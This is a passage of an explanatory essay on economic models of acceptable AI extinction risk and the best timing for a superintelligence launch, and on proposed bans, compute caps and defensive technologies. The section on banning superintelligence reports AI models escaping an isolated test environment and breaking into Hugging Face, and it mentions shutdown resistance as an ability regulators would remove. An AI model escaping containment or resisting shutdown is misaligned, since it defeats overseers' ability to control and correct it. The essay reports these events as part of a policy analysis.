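| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. For γ = 2, a year of life at today's average American consumption scores 6, and the ceiling is 7. Even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, which doesn't justify much risk of losing it.

If γ is 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often use values above 1.

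The answer also depends on how much the person deciding consumes. By the same formula, if γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about 11 years and would accept an 11% chance of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average would not want to run it at all.

### What longer lives would be worth

The model counts health as well as money, because an AI that speeds up research might also cure diseases. In a second version of the model, people take the whole risk of extinction at once, when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest one-time chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

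| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For the two higher values of γ, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited wealth. The model reduces the value of the future by 1% a year for discounting, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for deaths. A constant annual benefit is therefore worth 50 times its yearly value (1 ÷ 0.02). If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the benefit is worth about 67 times its yearly value (1 ÷ 0.015). That increase justifies a risk of up to about 25% (1 − 50/67), even if nobody gets richer.

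In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk, unless they also gain longer lives. With almost no discounting and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls to 3.1%. If the death rate also halves, it rises to 91%.

That figure depends heavily on an assumption about births. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and much of the benefit goes to people who would not otherwise have existed. In another of his examples, where the number of births is fixed and lifespans double, the largest acceptable risk is 50%.

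Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, but nobody could after extinction. Anyone who gives weight to this difference should accept less risk than the table allows.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Jones's rule requires people to know the yearly risk. Suppose that risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The average is 2%, so with γ = 2 people should not start. But if a test showed that the true figure was 0.5%, they should run the AI for 11 years, tripling their consumption at about a 5% risk of extinction. Paying for the test first could therefore be much better than starting without it or never starting.

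The risk might also fall while people wait, as Jones acknowledges. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to allow pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was better than not pausing in some cases.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence. He compares the launch to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies.

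Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives people more years on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. That is true for any risk below 97%.

A third option is to wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let *P* be the current chance of failure and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. On these assumptions, people live longest on average if they launch when *P* has fallen to:

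(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, this comes to 19%. The best delays for several starting risks, from Bostrom's results, are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
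| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also leads to a short wait because the safety work is soon finished.

The short delays depend on the questionable assumption that a constant 1/40, or 2.5%, of people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Using that rate in the formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to 6%. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay in such a case is probably still years rather than months.

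Discounting can also greatly change the best time to launch. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the best plan without discounting is to launch at once. If people value each later year 3% less than the year before, the best plan is to wait 29 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after engineers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for roughly the first four months, then at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. A pause at that stage would be worth much more than an equally long pause now. He therefore advises reaching that stage quickly and then moving slowly, or in his words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

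He also considers tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. With such tests, people should plan to decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date. The tests help, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Across the eight scenarios he tries, the best policy still means launching with an average risk of between 4% and 21%. These risks are so high partly because he starts by assuming that a 99% risk is as likely as a 1% risk.

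### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about a great deal. If humanity could last another million equally valuable years, a one-year delay would lose only a millionth of the total value. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million.

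Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would take anything like the gambles in Bostrom's model, even for a chance to live to 1,000. More importantly, he thinks nobody should take such a risk with everyone's lives without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A patient can agree to a dangerous operation, but one company developing superintelligence might impose the risk on eight billion people.

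In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter. He wanted to study them separately, as one part of a more complicated view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means the delays in the paper are not a recommendation.

Both models also assume that someone can choose for everybody. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma model* calls it "a big if" whether society can make a collective decision about AI. Suppose instead that five developers each decide separately whether to launch an AI that is too dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

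Competition could make this worse, because the developer who wins gets much of the reward while everyone shares the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

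In Jones's formula, safety research can make human extinction more likely, because people may choose to run a safer AI for longer. If γ is 2 and the research cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the best length of time to run the AI rises from 4.5 years to 11, and the total risk of extinction rises from about 4% to 5%. People with this γ would still be better off by their own standards.

### Free research and controlled research

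Ecoffet and colleagues describe two imaginary societies that are useful for comparing bans, one with free research and one under a central agency. The agency would block some good ideas, as Deutsch warns, while the free society would allow dangerous ones.

A society could also close only the most dangerous fields of research and leave the rest free. Suppose that 5% of fields contain 90% of the danger and that all fields produce the same number of inventions. Closing that 5% would remove 90% of the danger but only 5% of the inventions. An agency that slowed all research equally would have to prevent 90% of the inventions to achieve the same safety. This is the best argument for the narrow restraint that Kurzweil wanted.

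Closing off dangerous fields of research works only if people know which fields are dangerous and can keep research out of them. General-purpose AI makes this harder because the same model can design both drugs and poisons, so closing a laboratory no longer stops research in its field. Recent proposals therefore mostly restrict the AI itself, and they vary widely in how much they would stop.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave |
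|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI development until a new agency has set rules | AI that falls below the banned level and lacks certain dangerous abilities |
| Ban on AI that builds better AI | AI development without people | AI that people develop, and its use in medicine and engineering |
| Aguirre's limits | Systems above caps on computing power, and many that combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence | Powerful tools that lack at least one of those three |
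| Protective technologies first | Nothing permanently | Everything, though some inventions would come later |

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligent AI on 3 September 2026, after AI systems had repeatedly broken out of tests that summer. In one case, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill has not become law.

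One U.S. proposal would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor advanced AI, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the rules could be dissolved, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

How much progress a ban on superintelligence would give up depends a lot on how it defines the term. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers AI that exceeds humans "across most domains". Both also include any AI that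 could disempower humanity.

The original wording might well cover models that people already use. A model that proves famous theorems, writes software and passes for an expert physicist matches people across a broad range of tasks, even though Claude Fable 5.2 still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) also argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban.

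The later wording is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but a regulator would still have to decide which domains to count. A vague ban could block useful medical models while lawyers argued over whether it covered a dangerous one.

### Banning AI that builds better AI

In November, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. It would cover recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced models without human input.

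This ban has a clearer purpose because it would slow the process that could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to react. Doctors could keep using their current models. The ban would give up less progress than a general pause, but it would also do less to reduce the dangers of existing AI.

Deciding what counts as "without human input" would be hard. AI already helps write software for its successors. The AI agents that looked for ways to make models less sycophantic were also improving AI, so a carelessly written law could ban some of the most useful safety research. If the law required only a human signature, a company could hire someone to approve the work without reviewing it.

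A better rule might reserve a share of the work for people. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, development could go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, however fast the machines were. If they had to do a quarter, the limit would be four times. Inspectors would still need a way to measure the shares.

### How soon a rule goes out of date

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that models' time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The title of METR's report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to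 measure* (2026), describes two problems for regulators.

At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year. Suppose Congress decided to require a licence for any model with a time horizon ten times the current best. The leading companies would reach that threshold in about a year. If Congress took two years to pass the law, the best models would already have time horizons about ten times the threshold. A few years later, the rule might cover ordinary products from small companies, and inspectors would have far more developers to watch.

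The trend may not continue, and the length of a software task doesn't measure danger. But a law that names a fixed level of ability should at least require someone to review that level every few months.

Aguirre would limit the computing power used to train and run AI models. Companies would have to report how much they use, and AI chips could contain security features that enforce the limits. He thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. The most dangerous systems would also need strong safety guarantees before anyone developed or released them, while simpler ones would face lighter rules.

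A computing cap avoids the problem of measuring ability, but it gets looser over time. Suppose engineers learn each year to build an equally good model with a third as much computing. A model that needs 27 times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it might restrict computers that people have at home.

### Rivalry, cheating and lost cures

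A ban in one country might move the work to another. Bostrom warns that the research could go to the least cooperative states, or to armies if governments exempt national security. Even under a treaty, countries could cheat or accuse one another of cheating. A global authority strong enough to prevent this might become oppressive.

Donald Trump has shown no wish to negotiate a ban. According to Common Dreams, he told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." But he then talked about replacing the word "artificial" in government documents with "super", so he may not have meant superintelligence.

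Aguirre would guard against cheating through the supply of chips, since a secret project would need many of them. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of finding such a project. If building the banned system takes two years, they have a 71% chance of finding the project before it finishes. If better methods shorten the work to six months, the chance falls to 26%. A treaty would therefore be easiest to enforce while building such a system still takes a lot of time and hardware.

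Bostrom suggests a more modest step for two countries that are about equally advanced. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. A single company with a clear lead could also use part of that lead to work on safety. That would need no treaty and would end when a rival caught up, but the leading companies are only months apart.

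If a pause in AI development comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If researchers keep improving chips and methods during the pause, AI might advance explosively when it ends. A pause could also quietly become permanent.

The most serious argument against a ban on superintelligence is that it would delay cures, since 62 million people die every year. But that number is the most deaths a year's delay could cause, not a reasonable estimate, because a superintelligence would not stop all deaths on the day it arrived. Its drugs would need trials and factories. Medical research would also continue under a ban. Aguirre argues that people can get the benefits from AI tools, and AI has already helped to find a promising drug for scarred lungs. The loss from a ban is the difference between what a superintelligence could cure and what scientists with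 good tools could cure in the same time, and nobody knows how big that difference is.

### Protective technologies first

A government could instead try to change the order in which inventions arrive. It could fund defenses such as vaccines, better encryption and ways of testing AI before they are needed, and delay some of the more dangerous work until those defenses are ready. The idea goes back at least to Kurzweil's technological "immune systems".

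A big advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on everyone's cooperation. One country's ban on a dangerous invention doesn't stop a rival from building it, but a vaccine against an engineered virus works whether or not the rival has signed an agreement.

Joy doubted that people could build such defences in time, or safely. Drexler had proposed using a swarm of microscopic machines to protect living things from other, dangerous microscopic machines. Joy pointed out that the swarm might attack the living things instead, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. This is a good objection to a swarm of self-copying machines, but it doesn't apply to defences such as air filters.

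Funders could start with inventions that would help an attacker very little, such as better masks, faster vaccine factories and programs that check software for errors. Research on weaknesses in encryption is harder to classify, so the NSA's reported request for a pause and Goldwasser's case against slowing cryptography could both seem sensible.

Ordinary medicine may also belong on the list, because it reduces the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom imagines that people become confident they can slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying in the meantime than they would now face in ten years. Such a treatment would probably need long trials, so the sooner researchers start looking for one with ordinary AI tools, the better.
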